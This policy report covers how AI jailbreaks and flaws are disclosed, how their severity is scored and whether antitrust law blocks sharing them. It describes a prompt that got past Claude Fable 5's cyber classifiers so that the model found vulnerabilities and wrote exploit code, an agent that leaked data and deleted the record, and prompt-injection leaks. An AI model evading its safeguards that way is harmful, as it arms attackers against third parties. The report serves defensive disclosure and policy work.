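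In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. Their main concern was that the developer decides whether a reported flaw is real. Under the scheme, each developer publishes a detailed model card, which describes the system's purpose and known limits. A researcher submits examples of inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data before ruling. Once the developer accepts a flaw, software periodically reruns the examples to check that the flaw hasn't come back.

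The panel would at least partly address Gleave's complaint about severity, and the automatic reruns might have caught Gemini 3 Pro's loss of an earlier fix. The scheme is less suited to flaws that several companies share. Because it defines a flaw as whatever contradicts a developer's own card, the same behaviour can count as a flaw in one model and not in another. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a card in which the developer declares that its model has no protections and that prompt injection is therefore out of scope. They try to limit this with a rule that brings a use into scope once enough people rely on it.

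Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that each company could make immediately. NDAs would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also warn governments and other affected developers at any time. Companies would publish their severity criteria, offer appeals, accept reports all year and regularly share jailbreak data and defences.

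In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse. It would check researchers' identities, grade each jailbreak by one standard, and tell every affected company at the same time, under a limited embargo. The companies would pay for the bounties. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company takes to fix a problem, which the Frontier Model Forum doesn't do for reports among its members.

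### What developers and coordinators have adopted

Researchers can now write a standard flaw report with FLARE-AI, a free tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built after consulting 49 people at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. If it does involve such material, the tool sends the user to the proper authorities. Only six fields are compulsory. The researcher can download the finished report or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The tool suggests recipients when the report names an affected model.

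CERT/CC accepts these reports in VINCE, its system for coordinating software vulnerabilities. Its staff and the institute's AI security response team review each report and, if warranted, contact other affected vendors. McIlvenny says this will let them look for the same flaw across platforms. FLARE-AI delivers the reports and CERT/CC coordinates with vendors, so the route that Longpre's group asked for in 2025 partly exists.

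It is too early to say whether the route works. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up fixes to future research. A company that receives a report through FLARE-AI can still decide that jailbreaks are out of scope.

Cattell's scheme was tested in 2024 at the hacker conference DEF CON. Participants received detailed model cards and had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues think the trial showed that the approach is feasible. The hard part is getting developers to accept an outside panel's authority over their own products, and no leading developer appears to have done so since.

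The clearest change by a developer is Anthropic's programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, set up after the US government intervened over the model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. As of August, the programme was unpaid and covered only cyberattack jailbreaks of that model, while Anthropic's bounty for weapons jailbreaks still required an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are no less dangerous. Another possible reason is that publishing a biological weapons jailbreak could do irreversible harm, but that risk wouldn't justify keeping the finding from another developer.

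OpenAI has also committed to telling others about flaws it finds in their software. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy for these reports, and the policy should apply to competitors' software too.

### Floods, leaks and flaws without a fix

Making reports easier to send also makes it easier to send bad ones. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, speakers described AI-written submissions with invented evidence, exaggerated severity and references to files that don't exist. With FLARE-AI, one such report could reach dozens of organisations, and each would have to work out that it was wrong.

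False reports are a strong reason to use a coordinator instead of sending every report to every company. If five companies receive the same false report, five teams have to check it, whereas CERT/CC could reject it once. Software can help screen reports. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told the CVE Program's forum that his team is developing a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, then summarises the report for a human reviewer. Jailbreak reports should be even easier to screen because the reviewer can run the prompt several times, though judging whether the answer would help someone build a weapon takes an expert. CERT/CC would need enough staff for this work, and the forum's participants described a shortage of people to check reports almost everywhere.

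Leaks are harder to deal with. A clearinghouse that held working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign governments. FLARE-AI avoids this problem by not storing reports, but each recipient keeps a copy. If, for illustration, each recipient had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, the risk of a leak would be about 10% with five recipients and about 45% with 30. That is a good reason to send full prompts only to the affected developers and the coordinator.

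CERT/CC's remedy for leaks is a short embargo, but AI developers may need more time. A developer can stop a chat interface from loading images within days, but changing how a model behaves can take much longer and may only partly work. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* quotes OpenAI as saying that some model problems "cannot be fixed directly". An embargo that lasts until the flaw is gone may therefore never end, but if it ends on a fixed date, the researcher may publish an attack that still works.

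Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this difficulty is exaggerated, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They are probably right about many individual jailbreaks. But FAR.AI's success with adapted prompts suggests that variants often still work after such a fix.

When developers can't fully fix a flaw, disclosing it can help people protect themselves. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that disclosures about machine-learning systems should do more to inform users. That would help a company decide whether to let an AI assistant read its email. It helps much less with a weapons jailbreak, because the potential victims aren't using the model and can't protect themselves by switching it off. In that case, the researcher can tell every affected developer privately, give them a fixed period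 to reduce the risk, and then publish the type of attack and the defences that helped, without the prompt. An NDA that forbids contact with other developers prevents the researcher from warning every affected developer.

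## The Fable 5 dispute and shared scales for jailbreak severity

In June 2026 a dispute over a single jailbreak took one of the leading AI models offline for 19 days. Its developer, Anthropic, said rivals' models could already do what the jailbreak had made its own model do. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores lower if other models offer the same capability. On such a scale, a weakness can look minor because every developer's models share it.

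### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations, for defensive work. Because Fable 5 was for the public, Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests about hacking. It set them to block anything doubtful, including many harmless requests, so that they would be less likely to miss a real attack.

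Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The finding soon reached the US government. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos had alarmed the administration.

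On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the two models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS adds that officials had heard of successful jailbreaks by several other companies, and that the order came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and take the model down.

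People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, short programs that show a vulnerability is real. Security teams use them to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can build on them.

Anthropic said during the dispute that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic officials told the administration the technique was relatively simple and other models could produce the same results.

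Two security specialists largely agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised a letter of protest that nearly 150 security leaders signed.

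Anthropic then ran the comparison. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The results don't show that the safeguards worked as intended. Anthropic described what the jailbreak unlocked as routine defensive work, which fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. A list Anthropic published shortly afterwards includes exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block.

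Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably did more to settle the dispute than to hinder attackers.

Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement lets members share jailbreaks privately. It isn't clear whether Amazon shared this jailbreak under that agreement before the government heard about it. Even if Amazon did, the companies and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the jailbreak was.

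### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its five levels run from CJS-0, for informational findings, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

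Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and could do severe harm. If much of the output is wrong, the score falls, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
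- Ease of weaponization concerns the work and skill needed to turn a known technique into an attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since capability gain already takes account of hacking expertise.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. The assessor may not lower this level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

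Under the discoverability criterion, a jailbreak's severity score rises when somebody publishes it, which is reasonable for a measure of immediate danger. But a low score for a confidential finding is justified only if nobody else will find the flaw soon, and researchers sometimes find the same AI flaw within days of each other, as may have happened with ChatGPT's image leak.

### One jailbreak, scored twice

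Suppose a jailbreak makes a model find serious vulnerabilities that otherwise only top experts could find. It works on many kinds of software and needs only a single prompt, which somebody has posted online. The table shows one score for when no other model can find these vulnerabilities and another for when rivals' models can.

| Criterion | No other model can do the task | Rivals' models can do the task |
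|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest score | Zero |
| Breadth | Highest score | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Highest score | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Highest score | Not scored |
| Level | CJS-4 (Critical) | CJS-0 (Informational) |

The jailbreak is identical in both cases. Anthropic gives a similar example using Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, and nothing else could find it then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0 too.

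Anthropic decides what Fable 5 should block in much the same way. It aims to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but is willing to allow searches those models can already do. Blocking those searches would inconvenience defenders and barely affect attackers, who could use another model.

That argument is convincing when rival developers allow their models to do the task, but much less so when the models are supposed to refuse and do it only because the same jailbreak works on them. The attacker can get help elsewhere either way, but in the second case several companies have a flaw to fix. The draft compares a jailbreak with tools and information that attackers can already access, but it is unclear whether a rival's jailbroken model counts. Anthropic also didn't say whether the other models in its June test needed a jailbreak.

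A single jailbreak might make five companies' models write a kind of attack that they all normally refuse to write and that attackers can't get help with elsewhere. If only one company fixes its model, attackers can use the other four, so the fix prevents almost no harm. If jailbroken rival models count as existing tools, each company can score the jailbreak's capability gain as zero. Yet attackers would lose this help if all five companies fixed the jailbreak, and the same jailbreak could be critical if it worked on only one company's model.

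Suppose the companies then fix the vulnerability one at a time. The capability gain score stays at zero while at least two models are vulnerable, because each is an alternative to the other. When only one vulnerable model is left, its score jumps. The scale therefore puts the most pressure on the last company to fix its model.

The least protected model can also lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on other developers' models. FAR.AI's July test found that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 took few resources. If Grok's help therefore counts as "available", a jailbreak of a better-protected model would score low for any task that Grok can also do. An open-weight model would lower the scores permanently, because its developer can't recall downloaded copies.

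An assessor could correct for this, since the draft allows a higher level when the criteria understate the risk. A weakness shared by several developers seems a good reason to use that discretion, but the draft doesn't list it among its examples.

Working out the score could also help rivals. To measure capability gain properly, a developer has to try the task on other companies' models, as Anthropic did, and so learns which of them may have the same weakness. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them, but it made no similar promise to competitors. If each score came with a list of the other models on which the jailbreak worked, the scale could encourage developers to warn each other.

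### The Forum's scale and OWASP's AIVSS

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale, modelled on CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities. According to the headline of Ferreira's report, the Forum's scale grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three criteria in Anthropic's draft. The headline doesn't mention discoverability, but this is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it, since a headline can easily leave out a criterion.

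The Forum's proposal could have more influence than the draft because the Forum includes OpenAI and Meta as well as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Anthropic had named as partners. But if the Forum defines capability gain as Anthropic does, weaknesses that all its members share will also score low on its scale.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) instead rates what an attack could do inside a particular product. The project released version 0.8 in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS starts with the CVSS score of a published CVE and adjusts it for the risks of AI agents, the level of threat and any protections in place, so the result reflects what the agent can do and reach in a specific environment. OWASP applies the method to ten agent risks, including tool misuse and tampering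 with an agent's memory.

If two AI code editors vulnerable to Marzouk's attacks give their agents the same access and have similar protections, AIVSS should give the flaw a similar score in both, regardless of how many competitors share it. AIVSS therefore suits recurring product flaws better than the CJS draft does. But it is hard to apply to a flaw without a CVE number, so it is a poor fit for most jailbreaks and for product flaws that companies decline to number.

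### Who should do the grading

The draft wouldn't remove a developer's incentive to grade its own flaws low. Resilient Cyber compares it to the vulnerability scoring systems that some software vendors maintain themselves, and expects similar doubts about its credibility. Assessors could easily disagree about capability gain, because the result depends on which other models they try and how much effort they put in. The ban on lowering a provisional level doesn't help much if the company chose the scores used to set that level.

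Anthropic can reply that published criteria are better than private ones, because a researcher who disagrees with a grade can point to the criterion that the company misapplied and repeat the comparison with other models. A developer also has to assess a jailbreak quickly to respond to it. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June fix. By Anthropic's account, CAISI found both versions extraordinarily strong.

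CNAS would give the government the main role. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models across the industry and grade them on four criteria:

- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent.
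- Unlocks are the abilities the jailbreak releases, and how dangerous they are.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

Depth has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, but it can matter in practice. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to longer agent tasks. An attacker who wants the model to carry out a whole intrusion needs a jailbreak that works on those longer tasks.

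Like the draft, CNAS's scale gives a low grade for abilities that are already available. But under CNAS's plan, the graders would test every jailbreak on many companies' models, so they would know when a weakness was widespread. They could then warn all the affected developers, perhaps at the monthly meetings with developers that the plan suggests, although it mentions sharing information only within the government.

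The June episode weakens the case for having the government grade jailbreaks, because the Commerce Department imposed controls while the severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute. CNAS draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the government acted that way because it had no standing process for assessing jailbreaks. This is plausible, but such a process would need skilled staff, and Axios reported doubts about how much cybersecurity expertise remained in the administration. The government would also have to convince companies that reporting a jailbreak wouldn't lead to another sudden ban.

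An independent standards body could avoid both conflicts of interest. Resilient Cyber suggests OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, and considers AIVSS the most natural choice. The writer acknowledges that he is a founding member of AIVSS. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and MITRE, so the developers would still have a say in the scale without controlling it alone.

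### What CVSS's record suggests

Software security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades, and many regard it as a poor guide to what to fix first. The base score rates how bad a vulnerability could be in theory and doesn't account for whether attackers are using it. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

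Newer methods are meant to add what CVSS leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. CISA has also replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision framework that accounts for more of the circumstances.

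The CJS draft partly avoids this problem because two of its four criteria, ease of weaponization and discoverability, affect how soon an attack might come. But neither requires evidence that anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak in active use that is causing devastating damage to power grids or banks. Active use isn't one of the criteria, though, so an assessor would have to account for it by raising the provisional level.

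Resilient Cyber also objects that the draft ignores where the model is running. A jailbroken agent that controls a company's production systems is far more dangerous than a jailbroken customer service chatbot. This omission is serious for a company deciding which of its own AI products to protect first. It matters less for the cases the draft was written for, in which a user wants the model's help to attack somebody else, because that user can use the answer whatever systems the model is connected to.

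CVSS stayed in use despite criticism partly because people needed a common way to describe the severity of vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, while the government treated it as a national security problem. With an agreed scale, they would at least have known whether they disagreed about what the jailbreak made possible, how many other models could do the same things, or how much either of those mattered.

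### Scales that give different answers

Other scales already exist. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which is also modelled on CVSS. JEF's first factor is a jailbreak's "Model Impact Radius", which apparently grows with the number of models affected.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses logs to grade the worst action an AI agent took during an attack. At the lowest level, L0, the agent refuses the attacker's instruction or does only what the user asked. At the highest, L6, it takes a series of increasingly harmful steps, such as sending private content to an outside address and then deleting the record. On a standard set of tests, one defence stopped every attack by the usual pass-or-fail measure, but the agent still leaked something it shouldn't have.

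| Scale | What it grades | Effect of rivals sharing the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CJS draft (Anthropic and partners) | Jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks | Can lower the score to zero |
| Frontier Model Forum's scale | Jailbreaks | Probably lowers the score, if capability gain means the same as in the draft |
| CNAS's proposal | Jailbreaks in any field | Can lower the score, if the ability counts as already available |
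| JEF (0din) | Jailbreak techniques | Apparently raises the score |
| AIVSS (OWASP) | Security flaws in AI agents | No direct effect |
| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | The worst action an agent took | No direct effect |

Resilient Cyber fears that every developer and regulator will have its own scale, leaving security teams to translate between them. The Forum's proposal reduces that risk somewhat, since its six members could share one scale. Some scales also cover different problems, so a company can use AIVSS to rate a flaw in its coding agent and a CJS level to rate a jailbreak of the model inside it.

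The conflict between JEF and the CJS draft is harder to resolve, because the two scales can rate the same jailbreak differently. In 2025, CERT/CC listed eight companies' services as vulnerable to one jailbreak. If a similar jailbreak helped with hacking, its reach would count towards a high JEF score, but each of the eight companies might be able to justify rating it CJS-0. One of those companies could infer from a low CJS score that its fix alone would achieve little, but the other seven would learn from the wide reach recorded in JEF that they should check their own models.

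## Whether antitrust law prevents developers from sharing flaws

Some companies hesitate to warn rivals about a jailbreak that affects the rivals' models because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on and discuss. In the United States, the legal risk of sending a rival a technical warning is low, and a 2015 law exempts much of this sharing. The risk becomes serious if rivals discuss what they will release and when.

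### How antitrust law treats talk between rivals

The main US rule, from the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without asking whether the agreement did harm in that case. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", comparing competition with and without the agreement, mainly to see whether it helps the companies raise prices or cut output, quality or innovation. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers or competitors who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

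Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, but it can help companies coordinate. If three AI developers told each other what they planned to charge next quarter, each could raise its price knowing the others would too. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, therefore worry most about competitors sharing information on prices, costs, output and business plans, especially future ones.

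The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* was meant to reassure companies whose lawyers had warned them about sharing with competitors. The agencies reasoned that companies exchange such information to protect their networks, and that it is usually very technical and unlikely to help anyone raise prices. For example, knowing which server is attacking a rival doesn't let a bank charge more. Bill Baer, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called the matter "an antitrust no-brainer" in remarks the day the statement was released.

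The statement's examples mostly concern information about outside attacks, such as the digital fingerprint of a virus. A company that reports a flaw in its own product also tells a rival something about that product's quality. But the statement cites earlier cases that are closer to sharing flaws of this kind. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, asked the antitrust division about a plan for energy companies to exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities. The division had no objection as long as the companies discussed only security, and not prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

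Two letters from 1998 dealt with exchanging repairs for the Year 2000 problem, a very widespread recurring flaw in which programs that stored years as two digits could misread 2000 as 1900. The department was concerned that companies might use the exchange as cover for sharing prices or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers.

These documents describe what the agencies intend to do. They don't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing.

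### The 2015 exemption

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones, and a company can use it as a defence in private lawsuits.

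The antitrust exemption covers sharing fixes as well as flaws. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) includes "a method of defeating a security control" among cyber threat indicators. A defensive measure can be any technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. Microsoft could therefore have told Anthropic in 2023 how the Bing Chat image leak worked and which rule stopped it.

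The sender must check for and remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The recipient must keep what it receives secure and obey any lawful restrictions the sender sets. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act leaves contracts and trade secret rights intact, so a researcher who has signed a bounty programme's non-disclosure agreement can't use the Act to get around it. The Act also doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

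### Whether a jailbreak fits the definitions

The exemption depends on linked definitions. A "security vulnerability" is any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help defeat a "security control". A security control protects the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of an information system or its information" against unauthorised efforts to harm them.

The image leak fits easily because it breaches confidentiality. The definition of a cyber threat indicator even includes ways of getting a legitimate user to "unwittingly enable" the defeat of a security control, much as Bing Chat's users did.

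A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is harder to classify as a cybersecurity threat under the Act, because it leaks no data and leaves the system running. A developer could argue that its filters are security controls, and that the jailbreak damages the system's integrity by making it do what its owner forbade. A court could answer that the filters protect the public from the model's output, not the computer system from the user. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms of use, and a subscriber's jailbreak might fall under that exclusion.

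The exemption is more likely to cover warnings about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, because it applies to threats to "an information system", which doesn't have to belong to the developer. If a jailbroken model can write code for breaking into hospital networks, warning other developers helps prevent those attacks. The Act therefore probably gives more protection to a warning about the kind of jailbreak Amazon found in Claude Fable 5 than to a warning about a biological weapons jailbreak, even though the second warning could save more lives. No court appears to have ruled on either kind.

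A company that shares a jailbreak outside the definitions loses the exemption, but that doesn't make the sharing illegal. Courts would judge it under the rule of reason, which a technical description is still unlikely to violate.

### In force until 11 December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire in six days. It has lapsed twice since September 2025 and was revived each time. Cybersecurity Dive reported the first revival, and Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reported the second.

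| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| End of January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the latest extension of the cyber threat-sharing law, which moves its expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covered the extension's passage through Congress. In November, DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) confirmed that the stopgap was keeping the law's protections in place.

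If the Act lapses again, warnings that companies have already sent remain protected. A developer that warns a rival on 10 December would keep the exemption for that warning, but one that waits until 12 December would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law unless Congress acts.

A longer extension has support from both parties. Bills in both chambers would renew the Act until 2035, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants to add a ban on government pressure over speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries now want Congress to put the renewal into the annual defence bill.

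If fear of antitrust law were the main obstacle to sharing, sharing should have fallen noticeably when the exemption became unreliable. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and groups like his already had procedures in place. Many AI developers don't have such procedures, so his point about newcomers may apply more to them.

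### Guidelines the agencies withdrew

The 2014 statement relied partly on guidelines about collaboration among competitors, which the two agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) quotes their objection that the guidelines "risk creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". Safe harbours are conditions under which the agencies will normally leave a company alone. In 2023 they had already withdrawn safe harbours for exchanging information, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

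Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) notes that the agencies said the 2024 withdrawal didn't change how they would examine collaborations. They withdrew only the general guidelines, not the cybersecurity statement. But companies' lawyers lost a document they could cite when approving an exchange, and Morgan Lewis advised businesses to consult counsel before working with a competitor.

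The Justice Department (2026) announced on 23 February that the agencies were asking for public comments on possible new guidance. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and don't appear to have issued a replacement since.

### The position in the European Union

EU competition law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice need not amount to an agreement. A single message can be enough if one company tells a rival its future plans and the rival accepts the information without objecting. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

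The EU has no exemption like the one in the 2015 Act. Its main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, encourages organisations to share information about vulnerabilities in compliance with competition law. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. A technical warning would rarely need that defence, because it doesn't reveal how the sender will compete.

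EU officials seem less open to rivals slowing down together. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

### Three messages to a rival

Suppose two companies make AI code editors, and the first finds that an attacker can steal users' files through a feature both editors have. The first company could send its rival any of these messages.

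| Message | Example | Does the 2015 exemption apply? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical description | "Our editor leaked private text when it fetched a format description. Asking the user before contacting a new address stopped it." | Almost certainly | Low |
| Joint promise to delay | "Let's both hold back our next release until we've fixed this." | Not to the promise | High |
| Unreleased capabilities | "Here is what our next agent will be able to do." | Probably not | Moderate to high, depending on the detail |

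The technical description would carry little risk even without the exemption. The sender can add risk by including information the recipient doesn't need, such as the launch date of the version containing the fix.

The promise to delay is an agreement about output. Customers get both products later, and neither company has to worry about losing customers to the other while it waits. A good motive may not make the agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety. Either company can lawfully decide on its own to delay a release after hearing about the flaw, but it then risks the other releasing first.

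Two developers that agree to keep a flaw secret until both have fixed it run much less antitrust risk than two that agree to delay their products, because the secrecy agreement delays only the publication of the attack.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). As the headline suggests, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

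Lawyers disagree about whether companies need new legislation to collaborate on AI safety and security. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors about coordinated rollouts. Much of this argument is about agreements to slow down, so it is poor evidence that antitrust law prevents companies from warning each other about flaws.

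The list of unreleased capabilities is close to the "future competitive planning" that the 2015 Act excludes, and to the discussion of future products that the energy companies had to avoid in 2000. A rival that saw the list could copy a planned capability, or compete less hard if nothing important was planned. But the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also covers dangerous capabilities, and a developer may discover one before release. The developer can reduce the antitrust risk by describing only the dangerous capability, without dates or product plans, and sending the description to safety staff who have no part in commercial decisions.

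### Whether fear of antitrust law slows sharing

The best evidence that antitrust law prevents developers from sharing flaws comes from the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, who would know if members' lawyers were delaying this sharing. In June 2026 he told a House subcommittee that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. But *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) gives no example of a warning that antitrust law stopped or delayed, and the request for guidance also covers export controls.

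Four months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had said that its members' arrangements for sharing collections of jailbreaks ensured antitrust compliance. A collection of working jailbreaks is about as detailed as a security warning gets, so antitrust law evidently allows developers to share the most useful kind of warning. Anthropic had also warned rivals about many-shot jailbreaking before the agreement existed.

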